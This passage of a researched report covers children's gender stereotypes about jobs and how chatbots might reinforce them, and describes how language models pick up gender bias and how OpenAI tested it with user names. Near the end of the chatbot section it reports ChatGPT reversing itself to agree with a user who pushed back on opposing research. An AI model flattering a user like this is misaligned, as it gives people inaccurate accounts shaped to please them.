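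The stereotypes also differ between subjects that adults tend to group together. Master, Meltzoff and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence in children's gender stereotypes and motivation across STEM fields*, surveyed 2,765 pupils in two American regions. On average, the pupils thought computing and engineering were more for boys, mathematics was slightly more for girls, and science was equally for both or slightly more for girls. Their own interests followed a similar pattern, with clear gender gaps in computing and engineering and small or no gaps in mathematics and science.

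### Parents, friends and role models

In the social learning account that Kay Bussey and Albert Bandura applied to gender, children learn expectations and values from what people tell them, what they see others do, and what happens when they try something themselves. *The Interest Profiles and Interest Congruence of Male and Female Students* describes how a child whose parents encourage practical activities, and who does well at them, may come to expect success and then to like that kind of work.

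Research cited in *Gender Differences in Digital Learning During COVID-19* shows that parents give boys more opportunities for computing and sport, and girls more for reading and seeing friends. Children also hear opinions from other children. According to *Gender Stereotypes and Peer Selection in STEM Domains Among Children and Adolescents*, boys aged five to eight tend to name their own sex when asked who is usually good at STEM subjects, while girls are less likely to name theirs.

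A mother's job is a natural test of social learning, because her child sees its effects every day. For *Does the Stereotypicality of Mothers' Occupation Influence Children's Communal Occupational Aspirations*, Kvalø, Olsen and colleagues (2021) asked 72 Norwegian children aged four and a half to six how much they would like to be a nurse, a childcare teacher or a stay-at-home parent. Children whose mothers worked in occupations that were more than 65% female liked these roles more, by about 0.3 points on a three-point scale. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Among 106 children aged 6 to 13, the mother's occupation made no difference.

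Friends may matter more than mothers by school age, which is one explanation the researchers offer. But the older children answered online during the pandemic, some with a parent's help, and the final analysis covered two jobs instead of three. The result for the younger children could also be due to chance. Neither study included enough fathers to analyse, so the studies can't show whether a father who is a nurse influences his son.

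What fathers do at home seems to be related to the jobs their sons want. Gambaro, Wilhelm and Schober (2023), in *Gender typicality of occupational aspirations among immigrant and native youth*, cite a study of British adolescents in which boys whose fathers did more domestic work aspired to less male-dominated jobs. These families differ from others in many other ways, so the housework may not be the cause. Parents also pass on genes. A nurse's daughter who likes comforting people may have learned this from her mother, inherited some of it, or both.

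### From preschool play to teenage job interests

Play gives children years of practice before they know much about work. To see whether it predicts later interests, Kung used a large English study of children born in the early 1990s. When the children were three and a half, their parents reported how often they played with dolls, toy guns and so on. Kung compared children whose play was unusually masculine or feminine for their sex with children chosen at random from the rest of the study. At age 13, four hundred of them rated ten typically male jobs, such as ship captain and scientist, and ten typically female ones, such as florist and nurse.

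The children whose play was masculine at three were more interested in male-typical jobs ten years later than the comparison group (d = 0.27), and less interested in female-typical jobs (d = 0.45). These links held for both sexes, and after Kung allowed for family background and school performance. The children whose play was feminine showed no statistically significant difference from the comparison group in either interest. Kung suggests that play builds skills and shapes children's ideas of how typical they are as girls or boys. But nobody had measured the children's job interests at three, so an earlier preference could explain both the play and the later interests.

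Kung's averages also suggest that play accounted for only a small part of the difference between girls' and boys' job interests. Sex explained about half of the variation in job interests, while play explained 4 to 6%. The girls in the masculine group had played more boyishly than the boys in the feminine group, with average scores of 57 and 44 on a scale where higher means more masculine. At 13, those boys were still much more interested in male-typical jobs than those girls.

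Some of this is a statistical effect, since children chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average when measured again. Even so, something connected with being a girl or a boy seems to have mattered more than how these children played at age three. It could be pressure from schoolmates and adults, or biology.

### The case for inborn interests

Average differences in toy preferences between girls and boys appear by the end of the first year, as Kung notes, before children can understand what a job is. *Recalled Childhood Gender-Related Play Behaviour and Current Gender-Related Occupational Interests in University Students* cites research in more than 50 countries in which men were more drawn to jobs working with things, such as mechanic, and women to jobs working with people, such as nurse.

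These differences are also old. *Sex differences in adolescents' occupational aspirations* describes a 1918 survey of 1,666 American adolescents in which boys who wanted to work with engines outnumbered girls by more than 11 to 1, and girls who wanted to teach outnumbered boys by more than 12 to 1. Radio broadcasting had barely begun, so modern media can't have created the pattern.

A difference in ability doesn't explain why girls and boys want different jobs either. *The Interrelatedness of Gender-Stereotypical Interest Profiles and Students' Gender-Role Orientation* reports on about 4,400 German-speaking students. Girls and boys scored almost the same on reasoning (d = 0.07), but boys were much more interested in practical and technical activities (d = 0.89). A difference that large means the average boy is more interested in these activities than about four in five girls.

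Differences in men's and women's interests also match differences in the jobs they do. *All STEM fields are not created equal* combines results from the manuals of vocational interest tests, which report scores for large groups of test-takers. Across ten fields, from medical services to mechanics and electronics, the gap between men's and women's interests closely matched the share of women in the field. We would expect this pattern if interests drive job choice. That idea also explains why women have entered some sciences in large numbers but not others, which a general prejudice against women in science would not explain.

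The best evidence for a biological cause comes from congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), a genetic condition that exposes girls to high levels of androgens, hormones such as testosterone, before birth. Girls with CAH are raised as girls, yet on average they play more like boys. *Early Androgens Are Related to Childhood Sex-Typed Toy Preferences* (1992) found this in girls aged three to eight, compared with their unaffected female relatives. *Prenatal androgen exposure and children's gender-typed behavior and toy and playmate preferences* found the same in 43 girls with CAH, who also chose boys as playmates more often.

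*Early androgen exposure and human gender development* reports that more than a dozen studies in several countries have found more masculine play in girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), a condition that exposes them to high levels of androgens before birth. Children with CAH also take corticosteroids, but the drugs are unlikely to explain the difference, because boys with CAH take them too and don't become more masculine in their play.

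The effect reaches beyond toys. *Gendered occupational interests* (Beltz, Swanson and Berenbaum, 2011) found that girls and women with CAH were more interested in jobs that involve things than their unaffected female relatives were. *Enduring prenatal androgen effects on the female brain*, a brain-scan study of adults, found more male-typical brain anatomy in women with CAH than in closely matched women without it.

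### Replies to the inborn account

Girls with CAH are often born with partly masculine genitals, and *Fetal Androgens and Human Sexual Orientation* discusses the objection that parents may therefore treat them more like boys. Pasterski and colleagues (2005) observed families at play and found that parents praised daughters with CAH more for playing with girls' toys than they praised unaffected daughters. Ordinary encouragement is therefore a poor explanation for the girls' choices. But these girls' androgen exposure was far above the normal range for girls, so it is hard to tell from their results how much of the usual difference between girls and boys is due to hormones.

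Hormones may also work partly by changing how girls respond to social messages. In *Prenatal androgen exposure alters girls' responses to information indicating gender-appropriate behaviour*, Hines, Pasterski and colleagues (2016) told children which objects were for girls and let them watch women choose objects. Girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), which exposes them to high levels of androgens before birth, followed these cues less than other girls did. Some of the hormone effect may therefore depend on the social messages girls receive, so the usual split between inborn and learned causes is too simple.

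The interest tests have a different weakness. They mostly measure people old enough to choose a career, who have had years to learn what women and men are supposed to like, so the tests can show that interests predict jobs but not where the interests came from. *The Interest Profiles and Interest Congruence of Male and Female Students* also reports that predictions based on interests in things and people overestimate the share of women in engineering and computer science, the fields where the public debate is fiercest. Something besides those interests must be keeping women out of both fields.

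How people describe a job also affects whether it counts as working with things. Cheryan, Master and Meltzoff (2015), in *Cultural stereotypes as gatekeepers*, argue that Americans picture computing and engineering as lonely work with machines for people born brilliant, and that this picture steers girls away. But a programmer who designs software for hospital wards may spend half the week talking to nurses. If a girl who prefers people to machines has a false idea of such a job, she can rule it out even though it doesn't conflict with her interests.

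A purely biological account also has difficulty explaining change over time. Women now earn 63% of American bachelor's degrees in the biological sciences and 42% in mathematics and statistics, but only 21% in computer science and engineering, according to Master and colleagues. These shares have changed a good deal in 50 years, much too fast for genes to be responsible. A defender of the biological account could answer that women had always had these interests and followed them once universities and employers let them in. That is plausible for the biological sciences but less convincing for computing, which has no obvious barrier that mathematics lacks.

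Prenatal hormones probably contribute to girls' lower average interest in things, but no study establishes how much of the gap in job choices they explain. The experiments with closed folders show that a stereotype can create a gap between girls and boys even when the activities are the same.

### Why boys avoid caring work

Differences in interest in people and things explain why girls avoid machinery better than they explain why boys avoid nursing. In the 1918 survey, girls preferred working with people to working with things by 3.7 to 1, but boys were about equally interested in both. The German-speaking students were similar. Boys' average interest was 3.15 in social activities and 3.42 in practical and technical ones, while girls' averages were 3.67 and 2.54. So boys aren't especially averse to working with people, but few of them choose caring jobs.

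Gender schemas are one possible explanation, and what boys learn to avoid may matter as much as what attracts them. When Master and colleagues ran a further experiment with a stereotype that favoured girls, boys were the ones who lost interest in the activity. In the 2025 surveys, boys who believed that girls liked language arts more than boys did were less interested in it themselves. In the play study, masculine play at age three predicted a dislike of female-typical jobs more strongly than a liking for male-typical ones.

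Children's values also affect which jobs they want. Gambaro and colleagues cite a study of 6- to 11-year-olds in which boys ranked well-paid jobs higher than girls did, and many caring jobs pay badly. They also cite research in which teenage girls who valued helping others were more drawn to female-dominated jobs, while boys who valued it were not. The researchers attributed this to boys understanding "helping" as exercising authority and girls understanding it as being compassionate. If that is right, a chatbot that recommends nursing because it helps people will persuade more girls than boys, even if it uses the same words for both.

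Male role models in childcare are scarce even in Norway, one of the most gender-equal countries in the world, where men make up only about a tenth of the teaching staff in childcare centres. In Kvalø and colleagues' older group, boys' average interest in nursing and childcare was 1.46 on a scale where 1 means "not at all", and girls' was only 1.97. Most of the boys and most of the girls didn't want these jobs, so a campaign aimed only at removing boys' embarrassment might gain few recruits.

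### What the accounts predict about a new source of messages

Suppose a new source of stereotyped messages, such as a chatbot, enters children's lives. The accounts predict different effects.

| Account | Messages with the most effect | Children most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Gender schema | Statements that a job is for girls or for boys | Those who already sort activities by gender, especially when the job is new to them |
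| Expectancy-value | Hints about how hard, enjoyable or well paid a job is | Those unsure of their ability or of what the job involves |
| Social learning | Repeated examples of people like the child succeeding or failing | Those who see few such people in daily life |
| Inborn interests | None with a large effect on average interests | Those without a strong preference of their own |

If these predictions are right, leaving engineering off Ida's list might do less harm than a remark that lots of girls love being vets. The list doesn't label jobs by gender, so a gender schema would have little effect on how she responds to it. Ida can't be put off by a job that the chatbot never mentions, though she may not think of it either. The remark would encourage her, but her brother could take it as a reason to rule out veterinary medicine. According to expectancy-value theory, a list without labels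 could still influence Ida if every job on it was easy, because she might take this as a judgement of her ability.

In social learning theory, stories matter more because a character can try something and succeed. Such examples should matter most when a child has nobody to watch in real life. A boy who has never seen a man look after toddlers might get his only example from a chatbot, and that example could encourage him or put him off.

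If inborn interests explain most of the difference, most of it would remain even if chatbots treated girls and boys identically. A lasting gap in what children want would then not prove that chatbots caused it. But a chatbot could still affect a girl who likes machines if it answered her as though she were the average girl.

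## Experiments on how words, toys and television change children's ideas about jobs

The theories about girls' and boys' interests differ on which messages matter, but most predict that some do. Psychologists have tested this by giving different messages to different groups of children and comparing what the children then think. The messages came from teachers, stories, dolls and videos. None came from a chatbot, but these experiments are still the closest causal evidence on how a chatbot might affect children's ideas about work.

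### Job titles that mention women

In German, Dutch and French, most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. Speakers traditionally use the masculine plural for a mixed group, so the German *Ingenieure* can mean either male engineers or engineers in general. Speakers can instead name both forms, as in *Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure*. *Changing (S)Expectations* (Vervecken, Hannover and Wolter, 2013) reports experiments with 809 primary school pupils, who associated typically male jobs more strongly with women when they heard both forms.

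In *Yes I Can!*, Vervecken and Hannover (2015) then asked whether this changes what children think they could do themselves. Teachers in Germany and Belgium read out a list of jobs with a short description of each. Some classes heard that firemen are people who put out fires, and others heard the same about "firewomen and firemen". In the second of two experiments, 154 pupils aged 7 to 13 rated how confident they were that they could pass the qualifying test for each job when they grew up.

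For typically male jobs, girls' average confidence was 2.26 out of 5 when they heard only the masculine title and 2.52 when they heard both the masculine and feminine forms. Boys' confidence was 2.99 and 3.23. These averages imply gains of about 0.4 standard deviations for girls and 0.3 for boys, which is a lot for such a small change in wording. But girls who heard both forms were still less confident than boys who heard only the masculine one.

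Pupils who heard both forms thought the male jobs were easier to learn and to do, which statistically accounted for their extra confidence. They also gave the jobs lower status. Vervecken and Hannover argue that children already think of women's work as easier, so mentioning women makes a job seem less demanding.

In an earlier experiment, Liben, Bigler and Krogh described invented jobs to primary school children and showed a picture of either a man or a woman doing each one. Both girls and boys thought a job paid less and was easier when the picture showed a woman. So a female example may make a girl more confident that she could do a job while lowering her opinion of it. It may also make the job less attractive to boys. In Vervecken and Hannover's first experiment, with 435 pupils, boys who heard both the masculine and feminine forms of job titles thought stereotypically male jobs paid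 slightly less than did boys who heard only the masculine form (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.85). The girls' estimates did not change significantly.

Vervecken and Hannover gave each class a single version of the titles, so some classes may have had more balanced ideas from the start. In *Effects of Gender-Fair Language on the Cognitive Representation of Women*, Lenhart and Heckel (2025) avoided most of this problem by assigning children to the two versions within each class. They tested 218 German pupils aged 8 to 11, who first made up names for film characters with various jobs. Girls who read only the masculine title gave women's names to characters in an average of 1.9 of the nine typically male jobs, compared with 3.8 for girls who read both the masculine and feminine forms. Girls who read both forms were also more confident that they could do those jobs (d = 0.42), and about as confident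 as the boys.

Boys' confidence in typically male jobs was slightly lower with both forms, though the difference could easily be chance, and the wording made no difference to their confidence in typically female jobs such as nursing. This second, better-designed experiment therefore replicated the earlier gain for girls but not the one for boys.

Teenagers seem harder to influence. In *Can gender-fair language modify vocational representations?*, Sato, Pittet and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with French speakers aged 12 to 17, and published their plans before collecting the data. The teenagers rated how warm and competent people in various jobs were, and how much they would feel they belonged in those jobs. Naming both the masculine and feminine forms of a job title did not make their views more inclusive. The job's existing stereotype mattered most, especially for girls. Escasain,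 Gygax and colleagues (2025) varied the titles in descriptions of nursing and surgery for 222 people aged 12 to 19. According to Sato and colleagues, this made no significant difference to participants' sense of belonging either.

Age may be the reason, since a 15-year-old has had longer to learn who does which job. The reason may instead be that Sato and colleagues gave the teenagers detailed written descriptions of each job, whereas the younger children got a title and at most a sentence. An earlier experiment, in which French-speaking teenagers heard only the names of the jobs, did find some effects of wording. If the amount of information is the reason, a title matters most when a child has little else to go on, as with the girls who had to choose between activities in closed folders. The studies also measured different things, and a title could raise a girl's confidence without making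 her feel she would fit in.

English has few feminine job titles, but its wording can still affect children's ideas about who can do a job. Vervecken and Hannover describe an experiment in which the psychologist Janet Hyde told children about an invented job, "wudgemaker", calling the worker "he", "she", "they" or "he or she". Children who heard "he" thought women would be less good at the job than children who heard the other wordings did. In another study, some English-speaking children aged 6 to 11 did not accept that a title like "doctor" could apply to both women and men.

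### Being a scientist and doing science

A message can discourage girls without mentioning gender. "Let's be scientists" suggests that scientists are a particular kind of person, and a girl may wonder whether she is that kind, whereas "Let's do science" only suggests an activity. Children's books also tend to present scientists as a particular kind of person. Gladstone, Applebaum and Cimpian rated 422 best-selling biographies of scientists for *Mindset Messages in Children's STEM Biographies* and found that the books were much more likely to present a scientist's interest as fixed early in life than as something that developed.

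Rhodes, Leslie and colleagues (2019), in *Subtle Linguistic Cues Increase Girls’ Engagement in Science*, gave children aged four to nine a guessing game with optional extra rounds. Girls kept playing longer when the researchers had invited them to do science than when they had invited them to be scientists. *'Doing science,' rather than 'being scientists,'* (2019), a university's summary of research by Ryan Lei and colleagues, similarly reports that children became less sure that they could be scientists, but not less sure that they could do science.

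The same wording can also teach children a stereotype. *Maladaptive but malleable* (Wang, Cardarelli and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 872 children aged four and five. In the largest, 467 children learned four science concepts online over a month. Some heard about scientists and what scientists are like, while others heard about people who do science. Girls who heard about scientists were more likely than the other girls to predict that boys would be good at science (p = 0.009).

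The wording made no clear difference to the boys. In a second experiment with 206 children of colour, girls who heard about scientists grew to believe the stereotype more, while girls who heard about doing science did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that children who think scientists are a special kind of person look for clues about what kind, and mostly see men as examples.

These are good experiments, and the replication makes them more convincing than most. Their relevance to careers is less certain, because they measured interest in a game and beliefs about who is good at science, while a job is partly an identity. A girl who likes doing science will eventually have to imagine being a scientist, and it isn't obvious that avoiding the word "scientist" when she is four makes this easier when she is fourteen.

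### Saying that girls are as good as boys

A generic statement is a claim about a whole group, such as "boys are good at this". In the closed-folder experiments, one generic statement about what girls like was enough to put girls off an activity. The natural remedy, a generic statement in the other direction, can go wrong.

Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, tested this remedy on 640 American adults. Most read a short news item about real research that found no difference between girls' and boys' mathematics scores. The items differed only in how they worded the comparison. Everyone then said either which sex was naturally better at mathematics or which had to work harder at it, and the researchers counted the answers that favoured boys.

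| Wording | Answers favouring boys (%) |
|---|---:|
| No news item | 67 |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71 |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32 |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52 |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53 |

In a sentence like "girls do as well as boys," the group named last is presented as the standard and the other as catching up. We say that zebras are like horses, rather than the reverse, because horses are more familiar. Readers of the sentence about girls and boys seem to have concluded that boys were naturally good at math and that girls made up for less natural ability with effort. People who were asked directly whether such sentences were biased said they weren't, so a well-meaning teacher is unlikely to notice the problem.

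Children can learn a new stereotype from being told that one sex is as good as the other at something. Chestnut and her colleagues tested 337 children aged 7 to 11 for *Just as good* (2021). In the experiment, as described in Young's *Saying that girls are "just as good" as boys at maths* (2021), puppets told the children about boys and girls on another planet. The puppets talked about whistling, hopping on one foot, handstands and snapping, which the researchers chose because children were unlikely to associate them with either sex. Children who heard that boys were as good as girls at one of these activities tended to think girls were naturally better at it, and reversing the sentence reversed the effect. Saying that boys and girls were "equally good" favoured neither sex. The children's age made no difference to the results.

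Telling children that girls are as good as boys at something can suggest that boys are naturally better, but a speaker can weaken that impression with a gesture. *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues* (2025) reports two experiments with 320 children aged 8 to 11, in which an actress said that girls were as good as boys at an invented activity. Children were less likely to think that boys were naturally better if she held her hands level with each other while speaking. A chatbot that answers only in text cannot gesture, so its wording matters more.

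It may be safer not to talk about girls and boys as groups at all. Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. The children of parents who made generic statements more often held more stereotypes, even when the statements were like "Girls are good at soccer too!" Benitez and colleagues suggest instead praising a particular girl who is great at soccer.

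That advice is sensible, but it rests on a correlation. A father may tell his son that girls play soccer too because the boy has just said they don't. The closed-folder experiments suggest that a generic statement of equality can work, at least for a few minutes and for an unfamiliar activity. Paired job titles also mention gender, but without generalizing about women, which may be why they didn't put girls off.

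### Dolls, stories and television

Researchers have run few experiments that try to counter children's stereotypes. King, Scott and colleagues (2020) found only a few informative ones, including two on toys and jobs. In one, by Sherman and Zurbriggen, 37 American girls aged four to seven played for five minutes with either a Barbie or a Mrs. Potato Head. They then said which of ten jobs they could do when they grew up, and which a boy could do. On average, the girls said boys could do more of the jobs than they could, and the gap was wider among those who had played with Barbie. Whether Barbie wore a dress or a doctor's coat didn't seem to matter.

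The doctor's coat seemed to make no difference, which suggests that a costume can't turn a toy into a role model if everything else about the toy carries a different message. But with 37 girls and three dolls, each group had only about a dozen children, far too few to show that the coat had no effect. Coyle and Liben followed this up with a computer game about jobs, in which preschool girls played with either Barbie or a less feminine Playmobil character. The character's effect on the girls' interests depended partly on how much attention each girl paid to gender, as gender schema theory predicts, so an average for all girls could hide a strong effect on some of them.

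Stories can affect children quickly too. In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (2022), Block, Gonzalez and colleagues read two very short stories to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a science centre. In one version, the boys loved maths and grew up to have jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and grew up to have jobs such as writer. A second version swapped the girls and boys, and a third was about swimming and tennis.

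The children then sorted pictures of boys and girls, and words about maths and reading, by pressing one of two buttons. A child who sorts faster when boys and maths share a button has an automatic association between the two. This association was stronger after the traditional stories than after the swapped or sports stories. The stories had no significant effect on how strongly the children associated maths with themselves. Block and colleagues tested the sports group later than the other two, so comparisons with that group are less secure than the one between the traditional and swapped stories.

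Outside the laboratory, a study in Bangladesh found that stories written with gender equality in mind made children more willing to say that women and men should have the same roles as adults, according to *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. The analysis presents this study as an exception, because there is little causal evidence on whether biased schoolbooks affect children.

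Much of the evidence on television is correlational. Block and colleagues cite research linking frequent exposure to stereotyped programmes with more traditional attitudes about gender, but families with traditional attitudes may also choose those programmes. Song-Nichols and Young avoided this problem by running an experiment, *Gendered Robots Can Change Children’s Gender Stereotyping*, in which 45 children aged six to eight watched short videos of cartoon robots. Some children saw female robots in typically male jobs such as construction, and others saw them in typically female ones such as secretarial work. They found that the robots could change children's stereotypes. Of these experiments, this one most resembles using a chatbot, but the sample was small and the children watched the robots and didn't talk to them.

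### When counter-examples change nothing

In Block and colleagues' experiment, children linked maths with boys less after the swapped stories than after the traditional ones, at least partly because the traditional stories had strengthened the link. Neither version significantly changed how strongly children linked maths with themselves. Two stories may have been too few, or ideas about oneself may take longer to change. Either way, we can't treat a drop in stereotyping as evidence that a child will consider more jobs.

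Counter-examples also seem to work less well on boys. Block and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six-year-olds coloured in a picture of a girl solving a maths problem while a boy failed. The task weakened the association between maths and boys among the girls, but not among the boys. Boys have less reason to welcome that picture, since it shows a boy failing.

Children may also fail to take in examples of men in caring jobs. Wilbourn and Kee asked American children aged eight and nine to repeat short descriptions of people at work. When the person was a man in a typically female job, the children often turned him into a woman or added a more masculine job, such as making Henry the nurse a children's doctor too. They had less trouble with women in typically male jobs. A story about a male nurse might therefore do little to change a boy's ideas about jobs if he remembers the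 nurse as a doctor.

The sex of the person in an example matters most directly when the activity is new to the child. Lenhart and Heckel describe experiments in which children who heard stories about unfamiliar activities were more interested in trying them, and more willing to, when the gender cues in the story matched their own sex. By this account, a female ecologist could help Ida more than a female engineer could, because Ida had never heard of ecologists but already thinks of engineering as being for boys.

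### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers measured the effect within minutes, and even the longer follow-ups were short compared with the years between a conversation at age 10 and a first job.

| Experiment | Children | What changed | When the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vervecken and Hannover | 154, aged 7–13 | Confidence in typically male jobs | In the same lesson |
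| Lenhart and Heckel | 218, aged 8–11 | Girls' confidence in typically male jobs | In the same session |
| Block and colleagues | 336, aged 6–11 | Automatic link between maths and boys | Right after the stories |
| Kim, Bian and Jin | 96, aged 7 | Girls' interest in a game for smart children | About four days later |
| Wang and colleagues | 467, aged 4–5 | Girls' belief that boys are good at science | Over a month of lessons |

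Research on brilliance has found that girls of about seven avoid games for "really, really smart" children. In *Immediate and Long-term Effects of a Growth Mindset Intervention*, Kim, Bian and Jin showed some children animations explaining that intelligence can grow with practice and effort, and showed others animations about the brain in general. Girls were less interested than boys in such a game only if they had seen the general animations, and this was still true about four days later. The researchers call this a long-term effect, but four days is a short follow-up.

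A one-off message may work on some measures and not others, even on the same day. *Children's Gender Stereotypes in STEM Following a One-Shot Growth Mindset Intervention* reports on a museum science show about the idea that ability can grow. Children who saw the show had less bias in favour of boys on one measure of stereotypes about space science, but not on another. On the second measure, children who hadn't seen the show also gave even-handed answers, so there may have been little bias to reduce.

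Repetition probably turns a brief effect into a lasting one. SciComm Bites' *Hanging up your “scientist hat” and adopting better language* describes a field experiment with preschool teachers and more than 1,100 children. Some teachers learned to talk about doing science, and teachers' words predicted the children's interest in science days later. Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their month of lessons as durable. But Vervecken and Hannover knew of no study that had tested repeated exposure to paired job titles, and they proposed training some teachers to use them and following the pupils' aspirations over time. No experiment described here followed children until they chose a subject or a job.

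### From a classroom message to a chatbot's reply

The findings about wording should apply most directly to chatbots, because a sentence has the same grammar whoever writes it. A chatbot that reassures Ida that girls are just as good as boys at engineering could lead her to think that boys are naturally better at it. In German or French, a chatbot also has to choose between the masculine form alone and both the masculine and feminine forms every time it names a group of workers. The experiments suggest that using both forms would help girls of primary school age more than boys or teenagers.

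A chatbot can also repeat a message far more often than any of these researchers did. A child who uses one for homework every day might read hundreds of job titles and examples in a year. The effect could build up, or the child could stop noticing. The month of science lessons is some evidence that repeated wording can teach a stereotype, but the children were four and five and did not have an older child's knowledge of a job to weigh against the lessons. A chatbot can also write any number of stories like the ones Block and colleagues read aloud.

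When a teacher says "firewomen and firemen", the whole class hears it, but a chatbot answers one child. In these experiments, girls and boys within a group got the same message, so any difference between them came from how they responded to it. A chatbot could give Ida and her brother different messages.

A chatbot can also talk about the child herself, while the experiments mostly used messages about other people. A girl who hears that women can be engineers still has to conclude that she could be one, and the story experiment suggests that children don't readily take that step. If a chatbot tells her "you would make a good engineer", or "you would make a good nurse", she doesn't have to take it herself. Personal remarks might therefore have more effect than the messages in these experiments. They might also have less, because a child knows more about herself than about engineers in general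 and can tell when a compliment is wrong.

A child can also reply to a chatbot. The children in Block and colleagues' study could not ask Max whether he ever got bored with maths, but Ida can tell a chatbot that she hates the sight of blood and get a different list. This gives her some protection against a bad suggestion, if she notices that it is bad. But she can also bring her own stereotypes into the conversation. Wössner asked ChatGPT for research for and against the claim that gendered language strengthens stereotypes, and got equal numbers of papers on each side. When Wössner argued that the opposing papers were weaker than they looked, ChatGPT generated a reply agreeing and stating that most of the research supported the claim. A boy who tells a chatbot that nursing is for girls may get similar agreement.

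## How a chatbot's answer comes to depend on the user's gender

A chatbot can give Ida and her brother different job suggestions without anyone deciding that it should. The difference usually starts in the text the model learned from, and later training can shrink it, leave it unchanged or reverse it. It appears only when the chatbot has some sign of the user's gender.

### From training text to job suggestions

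A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the chatbot draws one at random, choosing likelier words more often. The first stage of training adjusts these probabilities to fit the human writing the model learns from. If writers have mostly put "she" near "nurse" and "he" near "engineer", the model will tend to do the same, even if none of them stated the stereotype.

Early language models clearly linked gender with occupation. One completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", according to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The study also cites research by Kotek and colleagues in which newer models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that stereotypically matched a person's gender.

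Developers then train the model further, first by showing it examples of good answers, then by having it write its own answers and rewarding the better ones, as judged by people or another AI system. This second step is called reinforcement learning. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning on 19 kinds of request, including career advice, and found that it made harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times rarer. Before this step, one model answered the question "What is 44:4" with a remark about infants when the user was called Melissa, and with one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was called Anthony. After it, both users got the answer 11.

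The links may still be in the model after this training. In a study that Eloundou and colleagues cite, GPT-4 still associated jobs with genders, but this had little effect on how it judged cover letters. A link that has little effect in one task could still affect answers in another that the training didn't cover.

Training can also push too far the other way. Tamkin and colleagues found that a model making decisions about people favoured women, whose odds of a good outcome were about 1.34 times men's. If a man had a 50% chance, a woman in the same position had about 57%. Overcorrection is a plausible explanation, though the result alone doesn't prove it.

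### How the chatbot learns who is asking

The clearest cue to a user's gender is a direct statement, such as a child writing "I'm a girl". A name is a weaker cue, since some names suit both sexes and a model may not recognise others. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of cue in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* by having four models invent profiles of people. One of the models, Command R+, made 24.6% of the men and 4.4% of the women politically conservative when it was given only a name. When the request stated the person's gender, the figures were 70% and 18%, so the gap grew from about 20 percentage points to 52.

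A stated label doesn't always strengthen a traditional bias. The same paper describes research in which GPT-4 favoured Black and Hispanic doctors for several training programmes when their résumés stated their race, but much less when only a surname suggested it. If gender works similarly, a chatbot might recommend engineering to a child who says she is a girl and nursing to one who gives only her name, Ida.

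The cue to a user's gender can come from an earlier conversation. ChatGPT's Memory feature saves facts about a user for later conversations, and in 2024 the most common saved fact was the user's name. It could save a name the user had mentioned only in passing. According to Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. Ida might sign a thank-you letter in a January chat and get job suggestions in March that depend on her name.

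The effect of a gender cue also depends on how the product stores it. The researchers supplied names both through Memory and through Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Harmful stereotypes were about twice as common with Memory, although the same kinds of request produced the most stereotypes with both. One possible reason is that OpenAI told the model in hidden instructions that a custom profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. If so, a company can reduce bias without retraining the model.

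Hobbies and school subjects are harder to deal with. Suppose Ida mentions that she does ballet. This is evidence of her interests, but also that she is a girl. If nine in ten of the children who do ballet in the training text are girls, "ballet" will make many of the same words more likely to follow as "girl" does. This can affect the model's answers even if it never states a guess about her gender, though researchers can look for one in its internal calculations.

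A user's interest in ballet is a good reason for a chatbot to suggest dance teaching, but not to leave out engineering. Changing only the user's name can't separate these two effects, because the hobby stays the same. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in what women and men write about and how they write.

Companies already have their products guess some things about users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, describes extra protections for anyone "known or predicted to be under 18". This guess is about age and is meant to protect teenagers, but it shows that a chatbot can treat a user as part of a group she never said she belonged to.

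### A small tilt over many answers

Suppose Ida and her brother ask a chatbot for job ideas, and these are the chances of each job coming first on the list. The figures are invented.

| First suggestion | Ida (%) | Her brother (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vet | 40 | 38 |
| Teacher | 14 | 10 |
| Nurse | 12 | 6 |
| Engineer | 10 | 16 |
| Something else | 24 | 30 |

If each twin asks once, there is about a 14% chance that only the brother gets engineer first (0.16 × 0.90) and about an 8% chance that only Ida does (0.10 × 0.84). A parent who saw only Ida get it first might conclude that the chatbot favoured girls. If only her brother did, a parent couldn't tell whether the cause was bias or chance, since an unbiased chatbot would also produce that result fairly often.

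Twenty answers each wouldn't settle it either. Engineer would still come first in Ida's answers at least as often as in her brother's more than a third of the time. With 1,000 answers each, we would expect engineer to come first in about 100 of hers and 160 of his, and an unbiased chatbot would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. So a researcher who can send thousands of requests can easily find a bias that is nearly impossible for a family to detect.

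By the same arithmetic, Ida would see engineer first in about five of 50 conversations, and her brother would in about eight of 50.

### OpenAI's test with names

In the 2024 study, Eloundou and colleagues applied this logic to about 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users. They sorted the prompts into 66 tasks and had the models answer them again as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs, without being shown which name went with which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.

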